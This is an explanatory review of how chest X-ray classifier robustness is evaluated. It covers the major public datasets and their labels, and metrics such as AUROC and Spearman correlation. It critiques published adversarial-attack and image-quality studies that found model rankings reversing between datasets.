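# Single-dataset evaluation of chest X-ray model robustness, and how rankings change between datasets

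## How chest X-ray models are tested and ranked for robustness

A chest X-ray model is a neural network that takes in a chest radiograph and returns a probability for each finding on a fixed list. Typical findings are pneumonia, pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Researchers train and compare many of these models on a handful of large public datasets, most of which each come from a single hospital. Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs or their source change.

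In a common kind of study, researchers train several models on one of these datasets, alter the images in some way, and find that model A's performance drops less than model B's. They then conclude that A's design is more robust for chest X-rays. But they have only observed that A beat B on one hospital's images, scored against that hospital's labels, and the order may not hold elsewhere. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, moved models from one dataset to another and saw the main accuracy score fall by 7 to 13 percentage points. The model that ranked first on the original dataset did not rank first on the new one. When A beats B on one dataset and loses to it on another, the change is called a ranking reversal.

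"One dataset" can mean three different things. Often, researchers train models on most of a dataset's images and test them on the rest. This is an internal test, in which the held-back patients share a hospital, scanners and a labelling method with the training patients. In other studies, researchers train models on a single source dataset and test them on several target datasets from other hospitals. The ranking may still depend on what the models learned from that one source. In a third kind of study, researchers test models of different origins on one hospital's images. This is an external test for any model trained elsewhere, but it yields only one ranking.

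According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025), only a minority of medical AI systems undergo an external test. The guide cites a systematic review of deep-learning studies that included one. Most models performed worse on the external data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported a performance drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Five public datasets and the origin of their labels

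Labelling a hundred thousand X-rays by hand is expensive, so most large datasets take their labels from radiologists' existing reports. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) ran two text-mining tools over reports from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and wrote grammatical rules to discard negated or doubtful mentions of a finding. They later extended the list from 8 findings to 14, which gave the dataset its current name, ChestX-ray14.

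*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives uncertain findings their own label. Its labelling program finds mentions of 14 observations in a report, classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label per observation. For consolidation (air spaces in the lung filled with fluid or other material), 12.8% of the training studies are labelled uncertain and only 6.8% positive, so counting uncertain as positive nearly triples the number of cases.

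*MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) released images and reports from a Boston hospital. A companion release, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), added labels produced by running the CheXpert program and a second labelling program on the reports. For *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019), a Spanish dataset, physicians labelled 27,593 reports by hand. A neural network trained on these reports then labelled the other 82,338.

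The labels in *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) come from the images rather than from reports. Seventeen radiologists labeled the images without clinical information about the patients. Three radiologists read each training image independently, and five agreed on the labels of each test image. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) points out that image-derived and report-derived labels can disagree substantially.

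| Dataset | Hospital | Size | Patient mix | Origin of labels | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, US | 112,120 images, 30,805 patients | Frontal views; 54% of images show none of the 14 findings | Reports, text mining | Wang and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues for the patient count |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, US | 224,316 images, 65,240 patients | Inpatients and outpatients, 2002–2017 | Reports, rule-based program; small expert-read validation and test sets | Irvin and colleagues |
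| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, US | 377,110 images, 65,379 patients | Patients with an emergency-department chest X-ray, 2011–2016 | Reports, two rule-based programs | Johnson and colleagues |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante, Spain | 160,868 images, 67,625 patients | Ages 0 to 105, mean 58.5; 2009–2017 | Reports, part by physicians, the rest by a neural network | Bustos and colleagues |
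| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, Vietnam | 18,000 images | Adults, 2018–2020; about 70% with no finding | Images, read by radiologists | Nguyen and colleagues |

The patients differ more than the table suggests. Pleural effusion is labeled positive in about 40% of CheXpert's training studies, 23% of MIMIC-CXR's studies, 12% of ChestX-ray14's images, 8% of PadChest's studies and 4% of VinDr-CXR's training images. MIMIC-CXR includes X-rays from any ward, although *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes it as intensive-care data. The Boston team chose patients who had an X-ray in the emergency department, then collected all of their chest X-rays from the same years.

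Papers that use the same dataset can also use different images from it. Rafferty and Rajan kept 14,180 CheXpert images after restricting the view and removing some images from the common classes. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper on synthetic edits to chest X-rays, uses 29,453. The kind of label can also vary within a dataset, because CheXpert also has 200 validation studies and 500 test studies that radiologists labelled from the images.

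### Matching the label lists

One X-ray can show several findings at once, so these models do multi-label classification. Each image's label is a list of zeros and ones, y = (y₁, …, y_K), with one entry for each of K findings. The network computes a raw score z_k for each finding and separately converts each score to a probability, p_k = 1/(1 + e^(−z_k)). The probabilities need not add up to 1, so an image can score high for both effusion and pneumonia.

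A chest X-ray model's output labels are fixed at training, but another hospital's dataset may use different ones. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use the same 14 categories. ChestX-ray14 also has 14, but they include "infiltration", "mass" and "nodule", which are not in CheXpert, while CheXpert has "lung opacity" and "lung lesion" instead. Before testing a model on an external dataset, researchers have to decide which labels to treat as equivalent.

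Rafferty and Rajan, who trained and tested on four datasets, cut the datasets' label lists down to six shared labels with a radiologist's guidance. They merged mass, nodule and CheXpert's "lung lesion" into "lung cancer", and dropped infiltration as too vague. The merged label is workable but imprecise. For example, one sample report published by Wang and colleagues describes a stable nodule as a likely hamartoma, a benign growth that would count as cancer under this label.

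Such choices can affect a ranking because researchers usually report a macro-average, the plain mean of the scores over all the labels they kept. Irvin and colleagues compared ways of handling uncertain labels and scored each finding separately. Counting uncertain labels as positive scored 0.858 on atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), compared with 0.811 for counting them as negative. On consolidation, it scored lower, at 0.899 compared with 0.932. The validation set had only 200 studies and the confidence intervals overlap, so either difference could be due to chance. If they are real, which method ranks higher can depend on which of the two findings researchers keep.

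### AUROC and thresholds

The scores in that comparison are AUROCs (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC). The AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the six positive–negative pairs, the model orders five correctly and gets only 0.4 against 0.6 wrong, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

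To act on an ordering, a hospital also needs a decision threshold, a score above which the model flags a patient. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who are flagged, and specificity is the share of patients without it who are not. In the small example, a threshold of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 1/2 and a specificity of 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 1 and leaves specificity at 2/3. The AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on any threshold.

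Fytas and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparisons because it also does not depend on how common the disease is, as long as the scores of sick and healthy patients keep the same distributions. The F1 score, a popular alternative, does depend on prevalence because it is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, and precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose a model detects pleural effusion with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, regardless of prevalence. Where 40% of patients have an effusion, as in CheXpert, 84% of its positive predictions are correct and F1 is 0.82. Where 4% have one, as in VinDr-CXR, only 25% are correct and F1 is 0.38.

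AUROC does not measure whether a threshold chosen on one dataset still works on another. Rafferty and Rajan set thresholds on the source dataset and kept them fixed. A ResNet50 (a widely used image network) trained on CheXpert had an average sensitivity of 0.84 and specificity of 0.79 on CheXpert, compared with 0.90 and 0.32 on MIMIC-CXR. This means that on MIMIC-CXR, for a typical finding, the network raised a false alarm for about two in three of the patients who did not have it.

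### Robust to what?

*A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found eight meanings of "robustness" in 274 publications, including tolerance of missing data and of wrong labels. Four changes matter most for rankings of chest X-ray models.

An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to an image's pixels, computed to make the model answer wrongly while the image looks the same to a person. The attacker usually works within a limit, such as a maximum distance between the original and altered images. The score is robust accuracy, the share of predictions that stay correct after the attack. It measures performance in something close to the worst case, which may look nothing like the accidental image changes that occur in a radiology department.

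Altered image quality covers accidental problems such as noise, blur, a change in brightness, a tilted patient or heavy file compression, rather than attempts to fool the model. Researchers usually imitate these problems by degrading clean test images, so the patients and labels stay the same. Balendran and colleagues found that this type of change was studied more often than any other.

Nearly everything changes at once in a new hospital or population, including the scanners, the patients, how common each disease is, and how radiologists write their reports. An external test measures the combined effect of these changes but does not by itself show which of them made the model perform worse.

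The last change is the removal of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in one dataset without being a sign of the disease. Rafferty and Rajan list text markers, chest drains and pacemakers as candidates. Chest drains treat pneumothorax, so a model that relies on them can score well on treated patients but miss untreated ones, who need the diagnosis more. Researchers erase the feature, or select patients in whom it is not correlated with the disease, and measure how far the score falls.

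These definitions don't guarantee that a model which does well under one change will do well under another. Claims that a model "is robust" also often rest on little evidence. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 biomedical foundation models, which are pretrained on very large collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. It found no robustness tests for 31.4% of them. A third relied on steady performance across several datasets, which Xian and colleagues regard as a convenient proxy, not a guarantee. Only 9.8% had a test on data from external sites.

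### Two meanings of "more robust"

Even for the same kind of change, the choice of measure can alter which model ranks first. Suppose model A has an AUROC of 0.90 in the internal test and 0.82 at a new hospital, while model B has 0.80 and 0.78. A has the higher external score, so it is the better one to install at the new hospital. B has the smaller performance gap (internal score minus external score), 0.02 against 0.08, so it ranks first if the aim is to find which design is less affected by the move.

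The model with the highest external AUROC can differ from the one with the smallest gap between internal and external AUROC. Among seven networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained on ChestX-ray14 and tested on PadChest, ResNet101 had the highest external AUROC, 0.895, down from 0.913 on ChestX-ray14. ConvNeXt-B, a newer design, had the smallest gap, and its AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.873.

The gap is the easier of the two to misread. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5 on every dataset and so has a gap of zero. A negative gap like ConvNeXt-B's may only mean that the target dataset is easier. A gap therefore means little without the two scores it is calculated from.

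### Comparing two rankings

To say how far two datasets agree on the order of a whole set of models, researchers often use the Spearman correlation. Rank the n models on each dataset, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for the same order, −1 for the exact opposite, and near 0 for unrelated orders. (In this form the formula assumes that no two models tie.) Four invented models serve as an example:

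| Model | AUROC on dataset 1 | Rank | AUROC on dataset 2 | Rank | d | d² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.90 | 1 | 0.78 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Q | 0.88 | 2 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.85 | 3 | 0.74 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| S | 0.80 | 4 | 0.76 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, and n(n² − 1) is 4 × 15 = 60, so ρ = 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. A different model ranks first on each dataset, even though a ρ of 0.6 suggests fair agreement between the rankings.

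The coefficient gives no special weight to the top of the list. Swapping only P and Q would give a ρ of 0.8, and so would swapping only R and S, although only the first swap changes which model a hospital would buy. The coefficient also ignores the size of the differences, so a swap between models 0.001 apart in AUROC counts as much as a swap between models 0.1 apart. With four models there are only 24 possible orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly about 4% of the time.

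## Adversarial attacks: six training sets tested on three datasets

Most early studies of adversarial attacks on chest X-ray models used a single dataset. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) described this as a hazard in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, then ran the same attack against six models, using images from three datasets. The model that ranked first on two of the datasets ranked fifth on the third. That reversal is too large to be sampling noise, but problems with the attack and the scoring make it hard to tell what caused it.

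### How the attack works

A neural network learns by adjusting its internal weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. If x is the image, y its labels, θ the weights and δ the change to the pixels, the attacker looks for

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

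The limit ε is the attack budget. By the usual convention, a budget of 1/255 lets an attack make each pixel lighter or darker by up to one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary greyscale image, a change nobody would notice.

Trying every combination of pixel changes would take forever, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel to raise the loss. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every pixel by the full ε in the harmful direction, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

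x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, it usually finds more damaging changes than FGSM within the same limit.

Computing the gradient requires the network's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. An attacker without the weights can try a transfer attack, which means computing the altered image on another network and hoping it also fools the target.

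### Sixteen papers with one dataset each

Ghamizi and colleagues started from two existing surveys and collected 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Each paper used only one chest X-ray dataset. Five used ChestX-ray14, and nine used pneumonia or COVID-19 collections. Nine papers tested only one network architecture, and only five covered attackers with less than full access to the network.

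Two papers reported that gradient-based attacks succeeded on ChestX-ray14 images 100% of the time, and a third, by Ma and colleagues, reported over 99%. Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the outcome depends heavily on which datasets the training and test images came from, and that these results therefore don't show that chest X-ray models in general have no resistance to PGD.

They also object that nine of the papers reduced the task to a yes-or-no diagnosis. They think this makes models look more robust than they are, because a classifier with many labels is easier to attack. The evidence in their survey is mixed, since Ma and colleagues found that models became slightly less vulnerable as the number of classes grew.

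### Scoring the top k findings

Ordinary accuracy assumes one right answer per image, so Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-robust accuracy for multi-label X-rays. For each attacked image, they take the k findings with the highest model outputs and the k findings that rank highest in the image's labels, and compute

acc_k = (number of findings on both lists) / k

The model's score is the mean of the image scores over all attacked images. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis, and after the attack the model's three highest outputs are effusion, pneumonia and mass. Two of the three match, so the image scores 2/3 for k = 3. For k = 1, only the highest output counts, and the measure reduces to ordinary robust accuracy.

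### The order on three datasets

The six models share one architecture, DenseNet-121, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, but they differ in their training images. Five were each trained on a single dataset: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest, MIMIC-CXR or RSNA (from the Radiological Society of North America). The sixth was trained on a mixture of ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. The single-dataset models came pretrained from an open-source library of chest X-ray datasets and models. The paper that introduced the library, *TorchXRayVision* (2021), recommends testing models on several external datasets.

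Ghamizi and colleagues drew 5,120 test images at random from each of ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest. They attacked each model with PGD, using 25 steps and a budget of 1/255, and computing the attack on that same model. The table gives the k-robust accuracy in per cent.

| Model's training data | ChestX-ray14, k=1 | CheXpert, k=1 | PadChest, k=1 | ChestX-ray14, k=3 | CheXpert, k=3 | PadChest, k=3 |
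| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 | 13.78 | 34.38 | 3.31 | 21.41 | 43.03 | 13.88 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 6.28 | 9.03 | 19.47 |
| PadChest | 8.25 | 11.78 | 12.06 | 34.94 | 22.66 | 53.59 |
| RSNA | 8.09 | 5.38 | 7.22 | 21.16 | 17.00 | 16.38 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 8.16 | 5.72 | 17.47 | 27.94 | 40.84 | 49.25 |
| Mixture of three | 4.78 | 5.56 | 8.62 | 32.12 | 19.09 | 37.69 |

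For k = 1, the ChestX-ray14 model has the highest score on ChestX-ray14 images and a larger lead on CheXpert images. Testing on only these two datasets would have missed the change in ranking on PadChest, where the same model falls to fifth of six and the MIMIC-CXR model leads.

The Spearman correlations between the datasets can be calculated from the ranks. Between ChestX-ray14 and PadChest at k = 1, for example, the ChestX-ray14 model moves four places, the MIMIC-CXR and mixture models move two places each, and the other three keep the same rank. The squared differences sum to 16 + 4 + 4 = 24, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 24/210 = 0.31.

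| Datasets compared | ρ for k=1 | ρ for k=3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| ChestX-ray14 and PadChest | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| CheXpert and PadChest | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Which datasets agree depends on k. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert give nearly the same order for k = 1 but only a loosely similar one for k = 3, while ChestX-ray14 and PadChest agree better for k = 3. Whether a second dataset seemed to confirm a researcher's ranking would therefore have depended on a scoring choice unrelated to hospitals.

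Most of the disagreement comes from the ChestX-ray14 model. Without it, all six correlations lie between 0.7 and 0.9. The other five models keep roughly the same order on all three datasets, with the PadChest and MIMIC-CXR models near the top and the CheXpert model at or near the bottom.

Models don't reliably do best on images from their own source dataset. The PadChest model ranks first on PadChest for k = 3, but the CheXpert model ranks last on CheXpert for both values of k.

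### Noise and weak attacks

With 5,120 images, a score near 8% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Some of the ranks are therefore ties. On ChestX-ray14 the PadChest, MIMIC-CXR and RSNA models scored 8.25%, 8.16% and 8.09% for k = 1, and a new sample of images could easily reorder them. The fall of the ChestX-ray14 model is another matter. On PadChest it trails the next model up by 3.9 points, almost nine times the standard error of the difference. (Ghamizi and colleagues tested one trained network per training set, so these errors leave out any variation from retraining.)

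It is much less certain that the scores measure resistance to attack. A larger budget ε allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, and more, so robust accuracy should fall as ε grows. For k = 3 it did, from 34.56% at a budget of 0.5/255 to 13% at 4/255. For k = 1 it rose, from 3.84% to 8.06%. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps are too few to search the larger space properly. That could explain why a score stops falling, but if it doubles under a stronger attack, something is probably also wrong with the measure.

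The transfer experiment on ChestX-ray14 images gives more reason for doubt. A white-box attack normally does much more damage than an attack computed on another model, because it uses the target model's own gradient. In this experiment, the two kinds of attack had similar effects in most cases. The MIMIC-CXR model scored 8.16% for k = 1 under the white-box attack and between 8.00% and 8.47% under attacks computed on the other five models. The mixture model even scored higher under the white-box attack (4.78%) than under the transferred attacks (2.25% to 2.53%).

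A simple explanation is that the borrowed attacks did almost nothing, and that the scores are close to what the models would get on unaltered images. If so, the table mostly ranks the models by how well their top outputs match each dataset's labels, and the ChestX-ray14 model's fall on PadChest reflects a failure to generalize to images from a Spanish hospital and has little to do with the attacks. The attacks may instead have transferred almost perfectly, but that explanation is less simple.

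The scores on clean images would settle this, but Ghamizi and colleagues do not list them beside the attacked scores. They say only that every model's average AUROC exceeds 0.79. Without a clean baseline for each cell, readers cannot tell how much accuracy the attack removed, because a fall from 15% to 14% and a fall from 90% to 14% would both appear as 14%.

### What counts as a correct top finding

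The definition of k-robust accuracy also doesn't work for images with no finding. Every label is zero, so all the labels tie for first place, and the "correct" top finding is whichever one the sorting routine returns. If the routine always returns the same label, a model gains credit on every image with no finding where it ranks that label highest. Over half of the images in ChestX-ray14 show none of its 14 findings.

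This alone could reverse a ranking, since the share of images without a finding differs between datasets. It might also explain why the ChestX-ray14 model scored 34.38% on CheXpert, more than twice its score on the dataset it was trained on, although Ghamizi and colleagues do not report how they broke ties. For k = 3, the problem also affects images with one or two findings, because arbitrary labels fill the remaining places.

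Ghamizi and colleagues' formal definition of k-robust accuracy, which uses the true labels, fits the numbers better than their description elsewhere in the paper, which uses the model's original prediction instead. Using the original prediction would remove the ties, since a model's outputs are rarely equal, and every model would score 100% before an attack. But the mixture model's 2.25% would then mean that a tiny change computed for a different network changed nearly all of its top predictions, while one computed for the model itself changed fewer.

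Each of the library's models has 18 outputs, but most of the source datasets lack labels for some of them. According to the library's documentation on GitHub, outputs without training labels "will predict randomly", and only the version trained on the combined data has all 18 trained. A meaningless output for, say, hernia doesn't affect the AUROC for pneumonia, but it can affect a top-k score by taking one of the top k places. Models with more untrained outputs are therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to their robustness.

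The reversal in the scores is therefore real, and it shows that one dataset was not enough to rank these six models by this measure. But it is poor evidence that the hospital that supplied a model's training data affects how easy the model is to attack.

### DenseNet against ResNet

Claims of the form "this architecture is more robust than that one" need a comparison in which only the architecture changes. Ghamizi and colleagues compared the DenseNet-121 trained on the mixture with a ResNet-50 and reported these scores in per cent:

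| Model | ChestX-ray14, k=1 | CheXpert, k=1 | PadChest, k=1 | ChestX-ray14, k=3 | CheXpert, k=3 | PadChest, k=3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-121 | 4.78 | 5.56 | 8.62 | 32.13 | 19.09 | 37.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 3.31 | 2.56 | 11.44 | 22.25 | 30.91 | 39.31 |

DenseNet scores higher than ResNet on ChestX-ray14 for every value of k, and ResNet scores higher on PadChest. On CheXpert, the higher-scoring model depends on k. For k = 1, the gaps on ChestX-ray14 and PadChest are each around four or more standard errors, so the ranking does reverse between these two datasets. For k = 3, ResNet's lead on PadChest is only 1.6 points and could be due to chance.

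The two networks may differ in more than architecture. Ghamizi and colleagues say that both were trained on the same mixture, but they call the second network "Resnet512", which resembles the name of a ready-made model in the library. That model's Hugging Face page lists five training datasets (PadChest, ChestX-ray14, RSNA, VinDr-CXR and SIIM), which do not include CheXpert, and an image size of 512 × 512 pixels. If they used this model, the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effects of training data and, probably, image resolution.

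### Conclusions that the tables do not support

Some of the paper's general statements match its tables poorly. Ghamizi and colleagues write that CheXpert images are the most vulnerable for every model except the one trained on ChestX-ray14. But only three of the six models have their lowest score on CheXpert images for k = 1, and only two do for k = 3.

Ghamizi and colleagues also conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust, but the evidence for this depends on the choice of k. On ChestX-ray14, the mixture model ranks fifth for k = 1 but second for k = 3, behind the PadChest model. For k = 3, it also beats two of the three models trained on its component datasets, on both ChestX-ray14 and PadChest images. Averaging over white-box and transfer attacks on ChestX-ray14, Ghamizi and colleagues name the mixture model the most robust for k = 3, at 35.6%.

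Another experiment used a targeted attack, which steers the model towards an answer the attacker chooses. Based on counts of which findings occur together in ChestX-ray14, the attack pushed each prediction towards findings that rarely accompany the model's top one. For instance, pneumothorax seldom appears with infiltration, so mistaking one for the other could be a more serious error than confusing two findings that often coincide. This attack did far more damage. The ChestX-ray14 model scored 2.69% for k = 1, compared with 13.78% under the ordinary attack.

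Ghamizi and colleagues write that the ChestX-ray14 model is the most robust to the targeted attack, as measured by robust accuracy and AUROC. They ran the attack with three loss functions and reported k = 1, k = 3 and AUROC for each, which gives nine comparisons. The ChestX-ray14 model leads in two, the PadChest model in five and the mixture model in two.

Switching to the targeted attack also changes the models' ranking on a single dataset. On ChestX-ray14 images with k = 1, the PadChest model drops from second to fifth and the mixture model rises from fifth to first under the version of the attack that uses cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. The Spearman correlation between the ordinary and targeted rankings is −0.14, lower than the correlation between the rankings on any two datasets under the ordinary attack. If two published studies rank models in opposite orders, the difference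 may therefore be due as much to the attacks they used as to the hospitals their images came from.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used newer methods to attack networks newer than DenseNet-121, but most have still tested on only one chest X-ray dataset.

*CoRPA* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025) compared seven architectures on MIMIC-CXR-JPG alone. Its attack alters the clinical findings in a radiology report, for example by leaving one out, and uses an image generator to create a new X-ray from the altered text. Networks that strongly resisted standard attacks such as PGD tended to do much worse on these generated images. The two kinds of test are very different, since PGD makes imperceptible changes to an existing X-ray.

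In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested seven training methods with PGD on mammograms, ultrasound images and chest X-rays. The chest X-rays all come from one collection of 6,432 images, classed as COVID-19, pneumonia or normal. Agreement across the three kinds of image would show that a method works for more than X-rays, but not that its lead on X-rays carries over to another hospital's X-rays.

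*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit, because only one of its four medical datasets, CheXpert, contains chest X-rays. The researchers attacked four convolutional networks and three transformers (networks that compare all parts of an image with each other). The transformers were easier to fool on all four datasets. On CheXpert, transfer attacks succeeded 100% of the time against transformers and 52.8% of the time against convolutional networks.

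That would be a rare case of a stable order, but Curl and colleagues used networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, without training them further on medical images, so the networks had never learned to recognise an effusion. Attack success also rose only slightly when the attack budget grew 16-fold, from 75.5% to 79.0% for transfer attacks on the convolutional networks. This may be because a network that gives wrong answers before the attack will look fooled at any budget.

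Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, found a reversal when they changed the task. They attacked three networks that detect only atelectasis and three that predict 15 labels at once. They do not name their dataset, although the labels resemble those of ChestX-ray14, and they leave tests on other datasets and institutions to future work. Their AUROCs before and after PGD were:

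| Task | Images | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atelectasis only | Unaltered | 0.793 | 0.756 | 0.678 |
| Atelectasis only | After PGD | 0.453 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| 15 labels | Unaltered | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.799 |
| 15 labels | After PGD | 0.564 | 0.503 | 0.496 |

DenseNet has the lowest AUROC after PGD on the atelectasis task and the highest on the 15-label task. Its AUROC also drops the most on the atelectasis task and the least on the 15-label task. Unlike Ghamizi and colleagues, Pal and colleagues give the clean scores, so it is clear that the attack caused the change of order. However, they report no confidence intervals, and ResNet and EfficientNet both fall to chance level on the 15-label task, so the order of those two is not meaningful there.

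The most recent of these studies, *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026), used only ChestX-ray14. It compared four encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers), each with a small classifier trained on top. The encoders learned by predicting hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. Three specialise in medical images, and the fourth, I-JEPA, learned from everyday photographs.

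Mansur and colleagues used attacks that need only the model's outputs. One of them, the Boundary Attack, starts with a change to the image large enough to flip the prediction, then shrinks that change while keeping the prediction flipped. I-JEPA had the highest AUROC on clean images, 0.65, and the lowest after this attack, 0.53. The other three models lost at most 0.01. When Mansur and colleagues changed the brightness or contrast instead, I-JEPA ranked first again.

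The classifier on top of the encoder also affected the order. With the original classifier, the encoder X-WIN tied for first after the Boundary Attack, at 0.63, and CheXWorld came third at 0.57. With a different kind of classifier on the same frozen encoders, CheXWorld came first at 0.65 and X-WIN last at 0.51. The original test used 1,000 images and the other used 3,000, so small differences between their results mean little, but X-WIN's drop from joint first to last is large.

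None of these five studies ranks its models on two named chest X-ray datasets, so they cannot confirm or refute the reversal that Ghamizi and colleagues found. They also don't agree on whether DenseNet or ResNet is more robust, the only comparison that several of them share. Pal and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task. Curl and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was the hardest convolutional network to fool, but they averaged over four datasets, three of which contain no X-rays.

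## Altered image quality: transformers against convolutional networks

Image quality also varies without an attacker, for example when a radiographer underexposes an X-ray or a patient moves. In the conference abstract *Vision Transformers are More Robust to Real-World Medical Image Variations* (2024), Chan compared one convolutional network with one transformer on ChestX-ray14 and concluded that transformers in general cope better with such variation. Tests on a second hospital's images support the narrower claim that transformers' decisions at a fixed threshold change less. Convolutional networks mostly kept their AUROC too, and the transformers' advantage may come more from pretraining than from architecture.

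### How the two architectures read an image

A convolutional network such as DenseNet-121, which Chan used, slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses over larger and larger areas.

A vision transformer, such as Chan's DeiT-B, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token takes in information from all the others, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. An extra token gathers information from the whole image, and the network bases its diagnosis on that token.

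*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (Muthyala, Yin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual explanation for why transformers might be more robust. Transformer layers progressively suppress local noise, and an extra token draws on so many patches that damage to one of them has little effect. This explanation makes sense for a small smudge, but a change in brightness affects every patch.

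### Chan's stress tests

Chan took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them further on 77,358 ChestX-ray14 images and tested them on 25,596 others. Both had a weighted AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 on the unaltered test images. Chan then altered the test images in seven ways: inverting black and white, flipping vertically, flipping horizontally, rotating, resizing, changing the brightness, and changing the contrast.

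The transformer had the higher AUROC after most of these changes (p < 0.01), and its predictions changed less after all of them (p < 0.0001). Chan measured how much the predictions changed with the Jaccard loss, which is the fraction of all predicted findings that were predicted only before or only after the image was altered. If a network predicts effusion and pneumonia for the original image, and effusion and mass for the altered one, two of the three findings were predicted only once, so the loss is 2/3. The loss measures consistency, not accuracy, so a network that gave every image the same diagnosis would have a perfect loss of 0.

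Chan's text does not state the strength of the changes or the size of the AUROC differences. With over 25,000 test images, even a trivial difference in consistency can have a tiny p-value. The strength of the changes matters because it varies so much between studies. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (2025) uses brightness shifts of 10–15%, while Mansur and colleagues multiplied brightness by up to 2.2.

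Some of Chan's changes are also odd choices for testing everyday variation. Software can reverse the light and dark areas of an X-ray by misreading its file format, but few hospitals would give a model upside-down X-rays.

### The same changes on two hospitals' images

In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) made a similar comparison on two datasets. They trained two convolutional networks (DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34) and two transformers (ViT and Swin) on CheXpert, then tested them on held-out CheXpert images and on MIMIC-CXR. They blurred the test images and changed their contrast, brightness, sharpness and gamma (which mainly lightens or darkens the mid-greys).

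At a fixed threshold, sensitivity and false-positive rate changed much less for the transformers than for the convolutional networks. The pattern was similar on both datasets, so the ranking of the two architectures on this measure stayed the same. However, AUROC stayed steady for all four networks in most cases. Sensitivity and false-positive rate can change without AUROC changing. For example, if darkening the images lowers every patient's score by the same amount, fewer patients cross the threshold, but the order of the patients, and therefore AUROC, stays the same.

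Islam and colleagues also trained DenseNet and ViT without ImageNet pretraining. This made ViT much less stable when the images were altered, although its AUROC on unaltered chest X-rays fell by at most 0.02 in any patient group they list. Testing only on unaltered images would therefore not have revealed the problem. Islam and colleagues suggest that pretraining may matter more than architecture. Chan pretrained both networks, so Chan's result may not apply to transformers trained from scratch.

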